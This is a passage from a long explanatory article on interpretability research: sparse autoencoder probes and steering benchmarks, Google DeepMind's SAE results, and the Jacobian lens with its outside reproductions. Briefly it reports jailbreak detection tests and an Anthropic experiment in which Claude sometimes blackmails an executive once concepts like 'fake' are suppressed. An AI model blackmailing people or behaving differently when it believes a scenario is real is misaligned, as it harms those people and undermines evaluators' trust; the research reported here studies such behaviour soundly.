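| Biology | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 |
| Other | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 |

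A probe that reads only the last token gets (0, 3) for both prompts, and one that reads the highest raw numbers gets (3, 3) for both, so neither can tell the prompts apart. An SAE with a biology feature can, because it does the subtraction at every token before taking the highest value, which gives 3 for one prompt and 0 for the other. Any other method that subtracts first could also tell them apart.

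Ordinary probes can learn to do this from raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe with two learned directions, q and v:

prediction = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ·v), with weights w = softmax(xₜ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v scores each token, and q determines how much each token counts. The softmax function turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with the highest number getting the most weight. If q and v are both (1, −1), the biology prompt scores about 2.8 and the other prompt about −0.1.

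The real datasets followed the same pattern. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, and fell to 8.7% when both could. Each win counts for about two percentage points because there were only a few dozen datasets, but the fairer comparison still removed more than half of the apparent wins.

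The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but early results repeatedly misled them. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the improvements vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection in *AxBench*. They worked at Stanford University and a group called Pr(AI)²R, none of them at a frontier laboratory. They took 500 Gemma Scope feature descriptions from Neuronpedia for each of four places in the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2. For each description, they collected 72 passages that contained the concept and 72 that didn't, mostly with a language model's help. The passages cost less than $0.00006 each, so the training data for one concept cost under a cent.

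The simplest alternative to a dictionary was the difference in means, which subtracts one set of average activations from another, as in the beginners' exercise that makes GPT-2 small's text happier. Another was prompting, or asking the model to include the concept. A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero, so an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero.

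| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a method introduced in *AxBench* | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits the labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

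The two SAE rows show that most of the failure at detection came from bad descriptions. Using labelled passages instead of descriptions to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were part of the problem, since Neuronpedia's method favoured individual words over more abstract ideas. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the features chosen with labelled passages, and choosing features that way did not improve steering.

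Wu and colleagues were promoting their own method, but their simplest baselines also beat the dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, partly rebutted this result in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). Using a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, they brought SAEs close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. Their result suggests that the dictionaries contained useful steering directions that the original test had missed. Dictionaries are still not the obvious choice for steering, because LoRA itself was well behind prompting and a supervised procedure needs the labelled data that SAEs were supposed to do without.

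### Is there one correct dictionary?

Early work on SAEs raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true features, each complete and indivisible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and on two from Gemma Scope. The team came from Durham University, Decode Research and Apollo Research, and included two independent researchers and Nanda.

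The researchers first moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilt activations more accurately, it had been missing the information in that feature. If it rebuilt them less accurately, the feature duplicated information it already had. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of those 657 fired on the phrase "make sure".

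Larger dictionaries miss less, but they also tend to combine separate concepts into single features. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can cover them with six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one fires. Because training penalises active features, it favours the second arrangement, even though "blue square" is less basic than "blue" or "square".

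Leask and colleagues looked for fused features by training a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second dictionary is also far from complete, since its parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions.

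Anyone who downloads a dictionary is also choosing how finely to divide the model's concepts. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

### SAEBench and the Matryoshka dictionary

If no dictionary is correct, developers need another way to tell whether a new design is better. They had mostly compared how accurately designs rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) added tests of how well dictionaries work for the tasks people want to use them for, for a total of eight measures. Several team members were independent, and others worked at Decode Research, University College London, MATS and Anthropic. The team trained and released more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, and also tested some from Gemma Scope.

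In one test, researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions from examples in which profession and gender went together, so that it learned both. They then switched off the dictionary features most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them. If the dictionary had separated the two concepts, the classifier should have become better at recognising professions. Most dictionary designs did worse on this test as they grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which generally improved.

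*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a design named after nested Russian dolls. The design counters feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest because other features have absorbed them.

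A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the activation for "pig" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for mammals and one for pigs, and each active feature adds 0.1 to the training loss. Separate features for the two directions rebuild the activation exactly, with a loss of 0.2. If the pig feature absorbs the mammal direction, it can rebuild the activation by itself, and the loss falls to 0.1. The mammal feature then stops firing on pigs.

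A Matryoshka SAE has several nested groups of features, and each group has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it:

loss = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖², plus a penalty for active features

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from group i. Suppose the smallest group contains the mammal feature but not the pig feature. This group's squared error on pigs is 1 if the mammal feature fires, because the pig direction is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption still lowers the penalty for active features by 0.1, but it now raises the error by 1, so training keeps the mammal feature firing on pigs.

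Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, although they rebuilt activations slightly less accurately than some older designs. Developers who looked only at reconstruction would not have chosen them. Adam Karvonen and Nanda had worked on both the design and the benchmark, so a test by people who had not worked on the design would be more convincing. The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage in the profession test also did not appear in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents such concepts poorly.

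Ordinary methods beat even SAEs with this design on several of the benchmark's tasks. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs find the same valuable features.

### What Google DeepMind did with the results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an earlier progress update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

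They had run their own experiment on detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data contained some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and the hardest test used different ones. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training data well. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also scored almost 0.05 lower on the new jailbreaks, so the dictionary had discarded some relevant information.

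Smith and colleagues say that results from outside projects contributed to their decision to change direction. They call their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and cite Kantamneni and colleagues on classification, Wu and colleagues on steering, and a 2024 study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

Much of the outside evidence, though, came from projects that included members of the DeepMind team, usually alongside junior researchers who worked elsewhere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the announcement and the classification study, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the announcement and the study on removing knowledge. Of the three studies, only *AxBench* had no authors from the DeepMind team.

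In December 2025, Google nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2. This was less of a reversal than it seems, because when the team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority in March, it said it would keep them as tools. By December it had moved towards what *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) called more pragmatic work, which can still include using dictionaries.

Outside influence is clearest in how Google trained the new set. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of instability in SAEs, notes that the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use a Matryoshka loss. Bart Bussmann, the design's lead author, was an independent researcher in early 2025. Smith and colleagues singled out the design that March as a sign of progress. Callum McDougall, who signed the March announcement and led the paper on Gemma Scope 2, had helped build SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs did best. Google's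 decision to adapt its dictionaries for chat models from those for base models seems to have come from inside. Smith and colleagues had recommended it after their own experiments.

Most outside test results were evidence against spending so much on dictionaries, and they don't explain why Google released a second set.

### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

Two months after Gemma Scope 2 came out, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether the usual measures could distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They worked at AXXX, HSE University and other institutes, and reported no funding beyond their jobs. They used an open code library to train their own dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, rather than testing Google's. Training each dictionary took about 12 hours on one GPU.

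The researchers made three restricted versions of the dictionaries. In one, the feature directions in the decoder were random and never changed. In another, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which text made a feature fire. In the mildest version, the decoder's directions could change but had to stay near their random starting points. This version scored very close to fully trained dictionaries. It scored 0.87 against their 0.90 for how well descriptions of its features predicted when they fired, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to detect a concept. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers edited one fact while keeping a related one, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still spoke French.

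These figures are less damning than they look, because "near" is a loose requirement. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, until its cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8. That turn can give it a similarity of 0.6 with whatever new direction training moves it toward. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change these features a lot. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. They explained about 60% of the variation in activations, against 85% for a trained dictionary, and scored about 0.6 on editing facts.

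The detection test is harder to defend. The best single feature in a dictionary with a random, frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as in a fully trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found something the model uses. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

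They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare, in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time. Each of the four designs they tried explained about 71% of the variation. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three, which included JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

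Gemma Scope 2 combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, so this finding is a warning to its users, especially those looking for rare behaviour. But nobody knows how closely the artificial data resemble a real model. The artificial features are independent of one another, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such correlations would only make the task harder.

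### Finding things nobody was looking for

Nearly all of these tests of usefulness begin with a known target, such as harmful requests or a concept from a list. If researchers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, a linear probe will usually detect it better and with much less compute. But they can't train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of. SAEs learn features without labels, so their defenders argue that SAEs are most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test by other means.

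In the experiment that counted against SAEs, Smith and colleagues also used them to find a flaw in their data. They looked for features that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and one of the best responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem without SAEs, except by reading through the data by hand.

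Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that fired on punctuation separated the two groups well, because the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop. Another feature fired on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled correct in a standard grammar dataset. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from that dataset, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels.

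They then found the same faults without a dictionary. For the AI-written text, they ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, fired most strongly on punctuation. Dictionaries weren't essential, but they had some practical advantages. A dictionary can show several patterns separately, while the classifier gives a single mixture of everything that separates two groups. Neuronpedia also already has descriptions of many features. It's unclear how much time this saves, because the evidence is anecdotal. A proper test would give two groups of researchers the same faulty datasets, give only one group a dictionary, and compare what they found and how long it took.

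Mistakes also do less harm in this kind of work. A researcher who uses a wrong description as a lead loses an hour, whereas a safety monitor that relies on it may let a harmful request through. But gaps in the dictionary matter in both cases. A researcher who finds nothing suspicious among the features may have missed a concept that the dictionary never learned or that another feature absorbed.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a University of Luxembourg survey of 138 studies, takes much the same view of when to use an SAE. It recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying directions taken straight from activations before using a dictionary to steer a model. It finds the case for SAEs stronger when people want to explore, or to reuse one set of features for many questions.

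Lamsiyah and colleagues also think that many studies disagree because they measure different things, such as whether a feature's description is accurate or whether the feature is useful for steering. Results also depend on the task. When researchers tested ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, a difference-in-means method scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3, although the two methods worked at different layers. Another group improved search across languages by using an SAE to remove signs of a text's language from its numerical summary. Researchers have also used features to select fine-tuning data and detect unsupported answers.

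Some of these successes need the same scrutiny that Kantamneni and colleagues gave the Anthropic result. One method improved Gemma 2 2B's sentiment classification by 37 points with one prompt wording but only 3 with another. Another method uses SAE features to correct errors caused by irrelevant documents, but it requires the correct answer in advance.

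## What happened after the Jacobian lens was released in July 2026?

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens (J-lens) on 6 July 2026. It turns an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output. A partial reproduction appeared the same day, and ready-made versions for dozens of open models followed within a week. By comparison, the main outside tests of Google's first Gemma Scope dictionaries came out the year after their release. In the J-lens's first five months, other people have copied it, failed to copy it, analysed it mathematically and improved it, which provides a detailed record of what one open release led to and who did the work.

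### How the lens works

The J-lens builds on an older method, the logit lens, which decodes an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. That works only if both layers use the same direction for the same concept. Early layers often use different directions, and the logit lens then produces nonsense. The J-lens translates the activation into the last layer's directions before decoding it.

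To find the translation, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic calculated how a tiny change to an activation at one layer affects the activations at the last layer. A grid of derivatives, called a Jacobian matrix, describes this effect. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number at the last layer for each unit of change in the j-th number at the earlier one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they average these matrices over a thousand ordinary texts:

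J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The readout is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ))

The function norm is the rescaling the model always applies before its output, and W_U is the model's matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every token. If J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens.

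As a toy example, suppose activations consist of two numbers. The last layer uses the first number for "legs" and the second for "spider", but a middle layer uses them the other way round. On a question about spiders, the middle layer's activation is (2, 0.5). The logit lens would read this as "legs". Now suppose two sample texts give these Jacobians:

| | Text A | Text B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
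| First row | 0.6, 1 | −0.6, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Second row | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The 1s, which swap the two numbers, are the same in both texts. The 0.6 and −0.6 depend on how the concept is used in each text, and they cancel out in the average. Multiplying (2, 0.5) by the average gives (0.5, 2), so the top word is now "spider".

Including later tokens also matters. After "Michael Jordan", the concept of basketball is useful to a model even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In Anthropic's own comparisons, versions of the lens that used only the current token scored just slightly better than the logit lens.

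### The spider and its eight legs

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the method with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens lists it partway through the model.

Outsiders can try a similar prompt on an open model. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial from 13 July, gives Gemma 3 4B the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, the top words shift to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

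The list alone doesn't prove that the model uses the spider concept to reach its answer. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for another. Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U·J_ℓ. They split the activation into a spider part, an ant part and a remainder r, and exchanged the two strengths:

h = a·v_spider + b·v_ant + r

h′ = b·v_spider + a·v_ant + r

The swap solves for the strengths of both concepts together, so the overlap that complicates ordinary steering doesn't disturb them. The swap may still affect other concepts. After the swap, Claude answered 6.

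Swaps often fail, so one successful example is weak evidence. In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another, such as France with China, and asked the model for various facts. *J-Space* reports that the model's answer fitted the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

Anthropic claims more broadly that these directions form a small workspace for flexible reasoning. About 25 of them are strongly active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the active ones, Claude still wrote fluently but lost almost all ability to reason in several steps. Removing any large part of a model would probably harm its reasoning, so the fact that Claude's fluency survived is important evidence for a workspace.

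### What Anthropic released and what it kept

Anthropic published code for fitting and reading the lens, under a licence that permits reuse, along with many of the prompts from its experiments. Neuronpedia hosted a public demonstration and added ten more models to it later that week. It also offered downloadable lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and asked people to contribute more lenses.

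Anthropic did not release Claude's weights or the web text it had used to fit Claude's lenses. Outsiders can use other text to fit lenses for other models. Neuronpedia fitted its Gemma 3 4B lens on 616 passages from WikiText, a public collection of Wikipedia articles, and published the exact command. The missing weights are a bigger obstacle, because outsiders need them to repeat the experiments most relevant to safety. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model normally never blackmails the executive in this scenario, but it sometimes did after researchers suppressed those concepts.

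The README for Anthropic's code, *jacobian-lens*, describes it as "Not maintained and not accepting contributions", so anyone who improved the method had to publish the improvement elsewhere.

### Why copying was cheap

The lens needs one square matrix per layer. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations are 2,304 numbers wide, each matrix has 5.3 million entries. The matrices for all 26 layers have about 138 million entries in total, less than twice the size of the small dictionary that covers only one place in the same model.

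Fitting a lens exactly takes one backward pass for each of the 2,304 numbers, on every prompt. A backward pass works from the output towards the input to calculate derivatives for every layer, and here takes about as much computation as running the model once. A thousand prompts of 128 tokens each would take roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two hours on the GPU that would need 31 hours to make the small dictionary. A thousand prompts may be more than necessary, because Anthropic found that ten worked almost as well. Twenty-five would take about three minutes on the same GPU.

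Each direction also comes labeled with its token, so nobody has to pay a language model to describe it. But concepts that need several tokens are hard to find this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of "photo", which could refer to a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism". By August, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) had proposed an extension to longer phrases.

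Actual fitting times varied with the hardware and the number of prompts. The smallest example in the table comes from *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide to language models, and the next from *jspace-lenses*, a set of files shared on Hugging Face. The largest is *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, from mid-July.

| Model | Prompts | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 | A laptop | About 11 hours |
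| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 40 | An Apple M4 laptop | About 6 hours |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 8 H200 GPUs | About 1 hour |
| Inkling | 250 | 16 H200 GPUs | 18.6 hours |

The lens for the 397-billion-parameter model was a quick trial by Neel Nanda's team. Individuals can make lenses for small models at home, but carefully fitting one to a very large model took about 300 GPU-hours.

### The review that Anthropic asked for

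Anthropic invited comments on its paper from neuroscientists, philosophers and Nanda, and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda's commentary includes what Anthropic calls an independent replication. It was independent of Anthropic, but Nanda used to work there and now leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. Nanda did the work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two MATS scholars who count as laboratory-linked because Nanda supervised them. They had an advance draft of the paper, so the speed of this first reproduction doesn't show how quickly the public could have done it.

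In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes fitting a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 passages of 128 tokens. The team made their own test questions and compared the J-lens with the logit lens. They also compared the hidden intermediate word with the final answer and with its own Chinese translation, to check whether the lens was only picking up something related.

The results were mixed. The lens found concepts behind foreign-language prompts and misspelled words, and swapping concepts worked for the foreign-language prompts. The lens scored poorly on passages that hint at a concept without naming it, but Nanda counts this as a success because the test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked high. Swaps only weakly affected what the model reported thinking about. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be because the team made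 mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The most informative result is for two-step questions like the spider one, such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If a model first finds France and then looks up its capital, replacing "France" should change the answer more than replacing "Paris" does in some layers. Anthropic found such layers in Claude, but in Qwen, replacing the answer always had a larger effect. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The model may get Paris directly by combining a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, with no intermediate step to intercept. On this evidence, the lens reads useful concepts in Qwen, but nobody has shown that it reads the steps of a chain of reasoning in that model.

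Nanda was still persuaded that models have some kind of working memory, and found the experiments on arithmetic in Claude especially convincing. That is reasonable, but some of the strongest evidence therefore comes from a closed model, and the attempt to repeat those experiments on an open one failed. Nanda also questioned the blackmail experiment, because suppressing words such as "fake" could change the model's behaviour just by making it less likely to write them.

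The team also quickly made a new finding when the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean" on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole phrases like these as single tokens. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But the test used only two prompts for each kind of text, chosen because the tokens were prominent on them, and removing the tokens instead of steering against them had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

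Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. A reader of the review tested this by using one of Neuronpedia's lenses, for Qwen2.5-7B, to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The reader set the criteria for success in advance. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690, where 0.5 is chance. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set. On control data with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591. The reader treats this as chance, although the error range, 0.532 to 0.659, is just above 0.5. The test was reported only in a comment under the review, but few of the longer follow-ups used criteria set in advance.

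### Reproductions on home computers

Most of the lenses individuals posted in July show that the code runs, but not that the results are right. Some of the work overlapped, and several projects have nearly the same name. One *jspace-lenses* repository covers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while *jspace lenses* has five other fits, including fits for two Gemma 4 models, and a record of its tests.

*JLence*, which names no institution, is a more thorough reproduction made on an Apple laptop-class chip with 64 GB of memory. It covers four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its code is based on a blog post's description of the method and doesn't depend on Anthropic's code, so mistakes in Anthropic's code would not carry over.

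*JLence* reports that five of six findings held up. One test asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. The gap was wider in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the J-lens ranked "Paris" between third and fifth in layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it in the hundreds or thousands.

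The sixth finding, selective damage, did not reproduce at any model size. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 J-lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing 40 random directions reduced it by nearly as much, 31.8%. Automatic abilities fell by 17.4% with the J-lens directions removed and by 42.9% with the random ones removed. Without the random comparison, the drop in reasoning could easily have been mistaken for a successful reproduction.

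Swapping "Spanish" for "French" also had a broader effect in Gemma, which switched to fluent French, than in Claude, which kept writing in Spanish. *JLence* attributes these failures mainly to model size, but the method differed too. The test on Gemma removed the same 40 directions for every input, whereas Anthropic identified the active directions separately each time. The tests on the smaller Qwen models also chose directions for each input, though with a simpler procedure than Anthropic's, and still found no selective damage. Nanda's list of reproduced experiments doesn't include this experiment either. No one has therefore publicly reproduced the part of Anthropic's evidence that most clearly distinguishes a workspace from an ordinary set of concept directions.

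### Why did the lens fail on GPT-2?

One self-described beginner, who was neither an AI researcher nor a developer, had AI write the code and tested the lens on an Intel Mac, using GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's most probable next token on 60 new prompts.

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, a task it should be better suited to. The first lens was fitted on only 30 text sequences, but refitting it on 150 barely changed the results. Anthropic also found ten prompts almost as good as a thousand, so a lack of text is unlikely to explain the poor performance.

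The code itself seems sound. With a matrix that leaves activations unchanged, the J-lens gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, as the formula requires. The calculated derivatives also matched the effects the tester measured after slightly changing the activations.

The first few tokens of a text often have unusually large activations. Leaving the first 32 out of the fit improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from about 8,320 to 408. That was still far behind the logit lens, so the choice of tokens explains only part of the failure.

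How the two lenses compare depends on the test. The logit lens is designed to show what the model would predict next if it stopped at a given layer. The J-lens is meant to show concepts that the model may use later, so it can be useful even if it predicts the next token badly. *JLence* shows this difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The logit lens matched or beat the J-lens at predicting the model's next token in the middle layers, but "Paris" appeared in the J-lens many layers earlier than in the logit lens.

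Model size also seems to matter. On the same next-token test at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens agreed with the model 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens's deficit was between 5.0 and 7.3 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error), compared with 8 to 9 in GPT-2 small, and it was smaller in the larger model no matter how far ahead the predicted token was. The GPT-2 tester nevertheless concluded that scale made the results worse, because the deficit in GPT-2 medium grew for tokens further ahead.

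GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, which fails completely on some other model families. The results fit a combination of a small model and a model family and test that both suit the logit lens. To separate these factors, someone would have to run both next-token and hidden-concept tests on one family at many sizes. GPT-2 has two larger versions that the tester didn't try.

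The J-lens won at seven of 11 layers after a change that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, but the tester treated this result with caution. The lens's top words across all 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all fillers such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a lens that always lists them can score well without reading anything from the model.

### The R-lens

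The J-lens is noisy in roughly the first third of a model. These early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words yet, or the method may fail to detect such content because errors build up as derivatives pass through every later layer. The R-lens, a modified version released later that summer or autumn, supports the second explanation.

The R-lens changes only how the backward pass assigns credit, so the model's output stays the same. Modern perceptrons multiply two numbers, which causes credit to be counted twice. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6. Multiplying each number by its derivative gives each credit for the whole 6, or 12 in total. The R-lens gives each number half the credit, or 3. It also treats the scaling factor in the model's normalisation steps as a constant, and the perceptron's curved activation function as a simple multiplication. Fitting takes almost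 no extra compute.

The test measured whether a hidden concept appeared among the top ten words, using the same five kinds of text, which include two-step questions, misspellings and rhymes. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on all but the smallest model of each of the two types tested, and its advantage grew with model size. The biggest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. For a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens found it at layer 14.

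This work had stronger comparisons than most of the home reproductions. It compared the R-lens with both the logit lens and the J-lens, and trained classifiers to estimate how early each concept was present. It also removed the directions for hidden concepts on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, accuracy fell most when the removed directions came from the R-lens, so the models seem to use the directions that lens finds.

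The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be somewhat too high. Its lens used only 25 prompts, and according to the released files, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, its settings were the best of several that the developers tried, while the J-lens had standard settings. If they chose those settings using the same questions as in the comparison, part of the gain comes from that choice. The growth with size is also based on only a handful of models, which differ in design as well as size.

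The R-lens is better described as laboratory-linked work that grew out of the commissioned review than as the work of independent volunteers, although it first appeared on a public forum. Blank, who hosts its files, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, was one of the scholars who had reproduced the J-lens with Nanda.

### What universities and other companies added

Outside mathematicians and engineers also tried to explain why the J-lens works. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) showed that it averages over the words a model may say later, and that this average comes mostly from a few concepts and the near future. Yan, Ding and colleagues also proposed a change that they found recovers hidden concepts better. They work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so this is also work from an AI laboratory.

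In October, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues at MIT and Cornell published an explanation of the lens, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026). They found that the lens favours directions along which a small change grows as it passes through the layers and has a similar effect at different positions in the text. In the toy example, these are the 1s that survive averaging. On open models, the lens found such directions better than standard alternatives did. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the directions form a workspace, since a model could in principle have many such directions without having a workspace.

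Others used the lens as a ready-made tool. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original view internally. It uses Neuronpedia's lenses for Qwen and Llama models. It also uses the chat version of Gemma, but Neuronpedia's Gemma lens came from the base model, a mismatch that someone who only downloaded the file could have missed. The researchers therefore fitted a new lens on 100 texts and checked that their code agreed with Anthropic's to eight decimal places.

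*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* extends the method to 24 stages in the training of one open model, something Anthropic's release didn't include. For most stages, it contains only the lens's effect on 32 random directions at one layer. This is enough to measure how much the lens changes over training, but not to read words from it. Full matrices are included only for the finished model.

### The J++ lens

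In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It includes the R-lens's changes to the backward pass, which came from scholars supervised at Google DeepMind. Kola Ayonrinde led the project in Anthropic's fellowship, and Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic. Within about three months of Anthropic publishing the original method, a project there had used these outside changes to it.

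The main addition deals with noisy tokens. The J-lens gives every token in the sample texts equal weight, so a few with extreme derivatives can distort the average. If seven equal groups of tokens have a derivative of 1 and an eighth has 25, the average is 4, which describes none of them. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, calculates a separate average Jacobian for each, and combines them:

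J_ℓ = w₁J_ℓ,₁ + w₂J_ℓ,₂ + … + w₈J_ℓ,₈

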